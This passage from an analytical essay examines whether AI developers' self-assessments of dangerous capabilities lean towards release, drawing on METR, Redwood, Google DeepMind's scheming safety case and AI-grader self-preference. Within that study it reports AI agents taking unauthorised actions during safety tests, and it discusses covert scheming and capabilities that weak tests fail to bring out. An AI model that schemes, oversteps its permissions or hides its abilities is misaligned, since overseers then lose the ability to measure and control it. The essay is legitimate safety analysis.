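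Neither figure is valid, because the revisions could only go one way. The five had already given worrying answers, so any of them who switched sides had to move towards "unlikely". The eleven who could have moved the other way had no chance to revise their answers.

An invented survey ten times as large shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose that, if 160 staff thought the question through, 20 would answer "likely" and 140 "unlikely", but a quarter of each group misreads it and ticks the wrong answer. In the first count, 50 people would tick "likely", 15 who mean it and 35 who don't. That is the same proportion as five in 16. The other 110 would tick "unlikely", five of them by mistake.

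A manager now talks to the 50 without pressuring them and clears up every misunderstanding. All 35 mistaken people switch to "unlikely", and the survey ends with 15 for "likely" instead of 20. The follow-up has corrected only the errors that made the model look dangerous.

This affects how to read METR's remark that it had no reason to expect the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, but even a full transcript of perfectly courteous conversations wouldn't settle the matter. At the invented rates, 70% of the people on the worrying side had misread the question, so four people on that side would all revise their answers about 24% of the time without any pressure.

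Following up with all 160 would give the right total of 20, but the sign test would still be invalid. There would be 35 revisions towards "unlikely" and five towards "likely", a split that a fair coin would produce less than once in a million tries, even though the procedure has no bias. More people would have answered "likely" by mistake simply because more people hold the view that it is unlikely. Detecting bias would require comparing the final count with the staff's considered opinion, which the real survey doesn't measure.

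The sample is also small. Five of the 16 (31%) rejected "unlikely" in their first answers. Even if the 16 were a random sample of qualified staff, that result would be compatible with a rejection rate anywhere from 11% to 59% among all such staff.

### Anchoring

The survey's wording could have influenced people before any follow-up began. In a classic experiment on anchoring, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

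In another of their experiments, the anchor came from the participants' own first steps in a calculation. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

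Professional training doesn't remove the anchoring effect. In 1981, Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle asked practising auditors how many companies per thousand had significant fraud among their top managers. They first asked some auditors whether the figure was above 10, and others whether it was above 200. The average estimates were about 17 and 43, respectively. The second group's average was far below the implausibly high anchor of 200, but still about two and a half times the first group's.

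These experiments only partly support METR's worry. The label on Anthropic's table gave staff no number to start from. It told them what their colleagues expected, which they could reasonably treat as some evidence, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. The experimenters also assigned the anchors at random, so they could measure the effect. Anthropic used the same wording for everybody, so nobody knows whether a neutral title would have changed any answers. Giving the neutral wording to half of the 16 would scarcely have helped, because with eight people in each group, a split of three worrying answers to none could easily be chance. The split would have to be at least four to none before chance became an unlikely explanation.

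### A fourfold gain in productivity

Anthropic's next major model was Claude Mythos Preview. Its system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests) reported a staff survey that put "productivity uplift" at about fourfold. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously, but that doubling the overall pace of progress would require an uplift about ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside could tell what the number meant. The AI safety group distinguishes several meanings:

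- Staff without AI would have to work four times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included, to be as useful as they are now.
- The company without AI would need four times as many people.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last of these is a much weaker claim, because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Extra people are also worth less than extra speed, since some work has to happen in sequence. Redwood's rough guess was that staff worked 1.55 times as fast with AI, and it believed well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

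Redwood then estimates what faster staff do for progress. If people work $L$ times as fast and have $C$ times as much computing power for experiments, research moves faster by a factor of roughly

$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

With $L=4$ and no extra computing power, this comes to about 2.15. But Redwood attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up by

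$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.15+\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.8$$

On this formula, staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's statement implies that they work around 40 times as fast, which under Redwood's formula would make progress more than five times as fast. The formula is also uncertain. Redwood considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

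Anthropic's figure for productivity was therefore more alarming than the outside guess, but its rule for converting productivity into progress was far less alarming. These differences offset each other. Redwood's 1.55 yields a speed-up of about 1.2, so both organisations placed Mythos Preview well short of doubling the pace of progress. Comparing only their conclusions would have missed both disagreements.

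Redwood also criticises a step in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that if AI had helped to make Mythos Preview unusually capable, the credit belonged to earlier models, so the finding didn't implicate Mythos Preview itself. Redwood thinks this is backwards, since a better model should speed up research even more than its predecessors did. It calls the issue minor to moderate.

People tend to overestimate their own productivity. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a later survey (METR, 2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who probably had the trial in mind, gave the lowest estimates of any group. When reported productivity is used to measure danger, overestimates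 push the assessment towards caution. METR feared the opposite effect from the wording of the February survey.

Counting output avoids relying on self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result.

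### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, so the argument about Mythos Preview concerned a different threshold, "dramatic acceleration", meaning a doubling of the pace of progress.

The newer threshold is better in one respect, because it covers a case that METR said the older one missed, where AI greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. But assessments under the new threshold can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A model can double the pace of research as an assistant and still be unable to do a junior researcher's job alone. It would then be below the old threshold but above the new one, without any change in the model. The reverse could happen if models could do a junior researcher's work but a shortage of computing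 power held back the pace.

Anthropic had moved its thresholds before. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed ASL-4 definition it had promised, which was to include tests meant to give early warning. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that policy changes follow a defined process that requires the board's approval.

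The 2026 rewrite also weakened the promise to pause. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed this among his complaints, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Critics may reasonably see such changes as favouring release, but the changes differ from directional bias in an assessment because a company can measure danger accurately and then decide to tolerate more of it. Detecting this greater tolerance requires applying the old and new rules to the same models and comparing the results.

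### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. It kept its rating of "low" for automated research, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic held this rating with less conviction because its best tests of research tasks had reached their ceiling. Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere in the report, raising its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

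Anthropic's public position on the new threshold was that AI made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026; Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Brinsa compares this with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

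Both versions put the best estimate below two, but they give readers different impressions. Suppose a company's central estimate is 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3. "Less than two" is then the more likely answer, but there is still a 37% chance that the true figure is two or more. That chance is the most important thing to know when a threshold is designed to give early warning.

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according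 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The understatement therefore arose mostly between Anthropic's private report and its public one. Anthropic's "just below two" and METR's 1.97 hardly differ. METR derived its figure from Anthropic's own data, so it is not an independent measurement and would share any error in those data.

### METR's estimate for October

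METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as that review. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, on terms that let the company redact non-public information. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is the team's judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

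The evidence does include such an interval for Anthropic's capability index, which combines many test results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio like this depends heavily on the date chosen to separate the two periods. When Anthropic fitted the same index in April, after Mythos Preview, the later growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one if the later period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure was higher because a single strong model dominated the shorter period.

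METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. METR thought the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It also thought further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

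Meanwhile, in informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Under Redwood's formula, a real twelvefold gain in speed would make progress about three times as fast, which is the top of METR's range.

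### Bias, newer models or different definitions

Between August and November, the public estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from "not yet" a factor of two to "around" two. Part of the increase came from newer models. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training one of these in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. An August assessment couldn't have counted models that didn't exist yet, so the gap between its figure and METR's October figure isn't a paired difference.

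The definitions also differ. METR compared the current pace with an earlier pace, whatever the cause of the change. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. "About two" and "less than two" can therefore both be accurate. Suppose the pace has doubled, from 1.0 to 2.0, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes research 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The true speedup from AI would be somewhat higher, because AI was surely already helping to some extent during the earlier period. This example doesn't show that Anthropic was right in August.

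| Models | Anthropic's reading | Outside reading | Same models and question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Risk very low | METR: risk very low, evidence inadequate | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Productivity up about fourfold | Redwood Research: staff about 1.55 times as fast | Same model, perhaps not the same question |
| Models up to 15 July | Speed-up below two | METR: plausible that the threshold had been crossed | Yes |
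| Models up to October | About 1.7 (Haiku 5.5 card) | METR, quoted by thezvi: around two | No, METR had newer models |

Redactions make the comparison even harder. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". That may be a good reason, but if the strongest signs of acceleration are also the most valuable trade secrets, removing them will make the public report look more reassuring than the private one, even if nobody intended it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose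 the right one.

A low estimate can also have causes other than commercial pressure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had no model to sell, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and according to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. If independent experts and the developer all estimated too low, the most likely explanation is that the change surprised everyone. Bias would show up as the developer underestimating by more than the independent experts did, but Anthropic's published figures for the autumn were higher than Greenblatt's forecast.

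The August report is therefore the one clear disagreement about the same models and the same threshold. It supports the claim that Anthropic's public wording conveyed less acceleration than its private evidence did, but it can't establish a tendency. A sign test on one pair gives a one-sided p-value of 1/2, and the February verdict doesn't add to the count because METR and Anthropic agreed. An analyst also can't count the flaws METR listed in the February survey as separate cases. Several of them were permissive, but they all belong to one survey, and METR was looking for reasons to doubt a reassuring result.

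A second pair may follow, because McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. A figure for October that used the same models, starting date and definition as METR's would give a real paired difference. But Anthropic's staff will have seen METR's answer of "around two" before they publish theirs, and that answer is now an anchor for their own estimate.

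## Outside reviews of developers' dangerous-capability findings

METR had access to Anthropic's private data, but most outsiders who check a developer's dangerous-capability findings have only the published documents. They can judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, but they can't repeat the measurements. Four reviews of this kind, from 2025 and 2026, examined findings by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several smaller developers.

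### Why a weak test favours release

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't bring it out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a developer's score a lower bound, which an outside team with better tools, more computing power or different ideas can exceed. A low score favours release, so failing to bring out an ability biases the assessment towards release even if the staff don't care how the test comes out.

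The software around a model, called a harness, can decide the result. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI notes that a harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed actions may let it finish a task that it never completes in a simpler one. The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 10% chance of passing a single-attempt test. If the testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success, the chance rises to

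$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

Elicitation also has no natural stopping point. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim for about as much enhancement as a motivated attacker would carry out, but say that testers can always improve the result further and that the right amount of effort is an open question. Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest a shortcut in which testers do some basic elicitation, then sort the remaining failures into those that more work would probably fix and those that reflect a real limit. An answer in the wrong format, for instance, is easy to fix. Harder cases take judgement, and a team that hopes for a low score may too readily call a failure a real limit.

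The table gives three cases in which the same model, or the same set of results, produced very different scores.

| Test | First score | Later or outside score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | The testers and their setup |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Credit for several attempts |
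| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers' better elicitation |

The RE-Bench case is a real paired difference of −0.30. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.24 in Anthropic's own tests, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores was therefore ten times the gap between the two models' scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR for the same pattern on other multi-step tasks. However, Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, so part of the gap may come from differences other than elicitation.

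### High scores and no stated limit

All three cases in the table appear in a 2025 online critique of how AI companies report dangerous-capability tests. The critique involved no new tests. It reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had written about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims of safety.

Many of the scores were high, and the companies hadn't explained why models with such scores were safe. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but didn't say what result would have shown that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance.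 For one group of three cyber tests, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

If a company doesn't set a limit in advance, its staff can decide whether a score is alarming after seeing it. Anthropic had said that one biology test could no longer rule out danger because Sonnet 3.7's scores were too close to the maximum. When it reported on the Claude 4 models, it said they were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention its earlier statement.

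Secrecy explains some of the gaps, because details of a weapons test could help an attacker, but it can't explain all of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. It found that each report included useful details that the other two left out, so each company had omitted something that a competitor was willing to publish.

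In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biorisk tests. Four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about such tests. Anthropic had published the most, with ten tests for Claude Opus 4 compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, but some of its figures were hard to interpret. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one danger threshold at five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores, and if they stop at 100%, nobody could reach that threshold.

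Ho and Berg also examined whether test results could lead people to overestimate the danger. Most public tests ask questions with short answers, and models had outscored the human experts on nearly all of them. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous, because making a weapon also takes practical skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to underreport or to test too little. They nevertheless found Anthropic "largely justified" in giving Opus 4 stricter safeguards, since the evidence left a serious risk plausible.

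None of the developers appears to have answered either review point by point, but their arguments have changed. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, several now rely on protections such as filters that block dangerous answers. These companies need a high score for their safeguards rather than a low danger score, so a permissive error would now matter most in the safeguard assessments. The article rates OpenAI's and especially Anthropic's evidence for their safeguards as decent, but finds almost no information in Google DeepMind's report. It also casts doubt on xAI's claim that its model answers no more than 1% of harmful requests even without filters.

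### Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. It has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both a very high level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation.
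- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm in this way. So anyone who doubts the conclusion has to dispute a premise or the scope of the claim.

Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett did both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used a method from older safety-critical industries in which reviewers list every doubt that could defeat a step of the argument.

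The reviewers had trouble working out what the argument covered. The argument didn't define "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

One claim supporting the first premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

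The CrowdStrike accident refutes the claim as Google DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither accident involved covert intent, so the two cases are better evidence of careless wording than of scheming.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked these abilities than if it had them. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the abilities as the tests measured them, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in real use. They gave no numbers because any figures would be highly subjective, but invented ones show how elicitation affects the strength of such evidence. Suppose that a model without an ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability still fails 60%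 of the time because the test is poor at bringing it out. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.60}\approx 1.6$$

Someone who was 50% confident that the ability is absent should be only 61% confident after a failure. If better elicitation cut the capable model's failure rate to 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 9.5, and the same failure would justify about 90% confidence.

Google DeepMind played a small part in the review, clarifying the main claim before the work began and getting a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers said that with closer contact, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before going further. They also praised the safety case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

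### Claude Mythos 5.1 and scarce expertise

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a *new* chemical or biological weapon. It calls this threshold CB-2. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. Anthropic's system card concludes that the model hasn't crossed CB-2, because it rarely has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

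Outside reviewers re-examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2. Their main worry was that the verdict depended heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third gave it 0 out of 4.

No expert gave a 4, the top rating, which denotes insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. This is only limited reassurance, because if nine experts took part, the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 28% of similar experts giving a 4.

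The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in a test of RNA sequence design. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the model's score changes when it has more.

The system card partly does so. In another version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. Anthropic changed the budget and the background material together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The effect on the verdict is probably small, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best human participants on the original version and Anthropic treats success on this test as necessary but not sufficient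 for CB-2.

Anthropic itself disclosed another, more important weakness in elicitation. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version shows the disqualifying weaknesses somewhat more strongly than the final model does. If so, the experts' results would understate the final model's danger, and Anthropic says that this "modestly" reduces its confidence.

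The system card also contains a result that doesn't fit well with its verdict. In a defensive exercise, five biologists worked with specialists in AI models on plans to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists' plans, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario", although the specialists kept a modest edge. Protecting a crop differs from making a weapon, but the exercise bears directly on whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and the outside reviewers didn't discuss it.

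The reviewers objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. METR had ten business days with the model, but tested only its ability to do AI research. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the reviewers.

At about the same time, another possible reference measurement became unavailable. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* adds that Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber evaluations after AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during the institute's tests. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions.

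### Reviewers who look for faults

Barrett's team set out to prove that Google DeepMind's system was unsafe. The team recommends this approach, which comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, because people who write a safety case tend to notice evidence that supports it. The approach is good for finding flaws, but it also biases the reviewers, so their list of flaws can't serve as a neutral reference for measuring the developer's bias.

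Suppose a developer's report contains twenty errors, ten that understate the danger and ten that overstate it. Reviewers who are looking for danger find nine of the first ten and two of the others. A sign test on the eleven errors they publish gives a one-sided p-value of 0.033, which looks like evidence of a permissive bias in a report that has none. (This is Anthropic's follow-up of only the worrying survey answers in reverse.)

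The choice of standard can also be biased. Barrett's team judged Google DeepMind's document by the rules for a release decision, although they didn't know whether anyone had used it for one. A research paper will nearly always fail that test. The 2025 critic acknowledged a similar problem, describing the examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, so the three cases in the table can't show how often developers' scores are too low. Outside teams may also be more likely to publish when they beat a developer's score. If a developer and an equally good outside team test many models, and the outside team publishes only the results where its score is higher, every published difference will be negative.

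Reviewers can also call a verdict unsupported without calling it wrong. After other researchers raised the score on one set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%, the critic still thought the model had no dangerous cyber abilities. Meta had reached the right verdict with an almost useless test. Similarly, when METR reviewed the staff survey, it accepted Anthropic's verdict but not its evidence. None of the four reviews includes its own danger score for a model, so none provides a paired difference for the final verdict.

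Reviewers sometimes praise what they find. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests of AI research ability and scheming. Praise or agreement is stronger evidence when it goes against the reviewer's leanings. Ho and Berg endorsed a cautious decision on Opus 4, which a critic worried about danger would find easy to accept. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 endorsed a reassuring verdict while looking for flaws in it. Their agreement supports Anthropic more strongly, though they saw only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

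A more neutral check would choose cases without regard to how suspicious they look. Epoch AI did this for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For each developer, it took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself and compared the developer's score with its own. It tested each model separately for a significant gap, which is a poor way to detect a bias shared by many models. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a gap must be at least 4.9 points to be significant in a two-sided test. If ten developers' scores were each 3 points above Epoch's, no single gap would be significant, but a sign test on all ten would give a one-sided p-value of 1/1024. Like the benchmarks described earlier, GPQA measures general ability, so even a clear result wouldn't establish whether developers' dangerous-capability scores are biased.

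### Findings that went against release

Developers do publish findings that go against their own interests. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action", because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a weapon. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had run 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons.

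These cases rule out the crudest suspicion, that a developer will call any model safe whatever its tests show. They are much weaker evidence about directional bias, because a biased assessor also finds danger when there is enough of it. If a developer's readings are always five points too low, a model with a true danger of 60 scores 55. It still crosses the threshold of 50 and gets the stricter safeguards, although the paired difference is −5. The bias changes the verdict only for models whose true danger lies between 50 and 55.

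Counting adverse verdicts does little to reveal bias. Suppose the true danger of a developer's models is spread evenly from 30 to 70, and a score above 50 counts as an adverse verdict. An unbiased assessor will put half of the models above that threshold, and an assessor who scores every model five points too low will put 37.5% there. Out of eight models, that is four adverse verdicts versus three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

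The consequences of a finding for the developer also matter. Anthropic released Opus 4 and OpenAI released Astra, both with restrictions, and only GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld. When the safeguards are ready, a company loses little by assuming that a model is dangerous. According to Anthropic's system card, the company may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections for it are already in place. Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, for which it had safeguards, and argued at length that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. A developer that leans towards release when it has a lot to lose from a finding would be expected to produce this pattern. An honest developer would produce it too, since CB-2 is much harder to reach, and Anthropic extended the model's safeguards anyway.

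A precautionary finding may also be too cautious. Ho and Berg thought the available tests were too weak to show whether this was true of Opus 4, so the sign of that paired difference is unknown. Comparing only released models distorts the comparison, so an outside review of GPT-6.1 Astra would be more valuable than most.

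## AI models that grade models from their own developer

Outside reviewers rarely have a second measurement of a dangerous capability, because producing one takes weeks. Getting a second result takes much less work when an AI model does the grading. Developers and researchers now often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are safe, and anyone who has kept the answers can give them to a different grader and compare the results. The comparison matters most when the grader and the tested model share a developer, because the grader may favour answers that resemble its own, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. In safety grading, this bias makes answers look safer than they are.

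### How an AI grader works

An AI grader receives a situation, a model's answer and written rules, and returns a label or a score. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used such graders to test AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off at a risky moment and asked the tested model for its next thought and action. In one record, a user has told the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but a video editor is still running and a warning has appeared that data may be lost. A model that clicks "shutdown anyway" has acted unsafely.

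Three graders then read the situation, the action and a note, hidden from the tested model, that explains the risk. The majority decides whether the action was safe. Testing 20 models on 1,249 situations produces almost 25,000 answers, far too many for a research team to read. As a check, three people each labelled 84 of the answers. Any two of them agreed 89% of the time, and a panel of five AI graders matched the final human label 79% of the time.

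The main panel consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four of the tested models came from these same companies. If a Claude grader gives Claude models high marks, though, the models may simply be safer, or the grader may be lenient with everybody. A simple model separates these explanations. The score that grader $g$ gives to model $m$ is

$$\text{score}_{gm}=\mu+L_g+Q_m+S_g\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{same developer}]$$

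where $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_g$ is the grader's general leniency and $Q_m$ is the quality of the model's answers. Self-preference is $S_g$, which counts only when the grader and the model share a developer. Giving the same answers to two graders removes $Q_m$. Removing $L_g$ also requires answers from other developers' models.

### Four swaps in AURA-Eval

Shang and colleagues tested for self-preference by replacing the grader from the tested model's developer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They kept the other two graders. The table shows the result for 250 situations per model.

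| Tested model | Judged safe, original panel | Judged safe, after the swap | Difference in points (95% interval) | Net difference in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | +2.0 (−1.1 to 4.8) | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 79.6% | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.8) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 69.6% | +0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) | 2 |

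All four differences are in the permissive direction. The sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with four pairs, so it could not have reached the 5% level. Even that p-value is too low, because the two Claude models share a swapped grader, and if that grader is lenient, both will probably shift the same way. Counting one sign per swapped grader leaves three signs and a p-value of 0.125.

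The signs are also unreliable. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference is a single answer out of 250. Graders vary by more than that when they grade the same answers again. In a separate check, the GPT-5.4 grader gave the same safety label in all three runs for only 94% of answers. Running the original panel twice would show how often a difference of one answer arises by chance.

The sizes of the four differences are also inconclusive. They average 0.9 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 1.9 if the four are treated as independent. They aren't fully independent, because the models faced the same 250 situations.

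A small shift in the panel's verdicts can nevertheless hide a larger one in a single grader. Replacing one of three votes changes the majority only when the other two graders disagree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of the answers, the panel's safe rate changes by

$$q\,(p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{new}})$$

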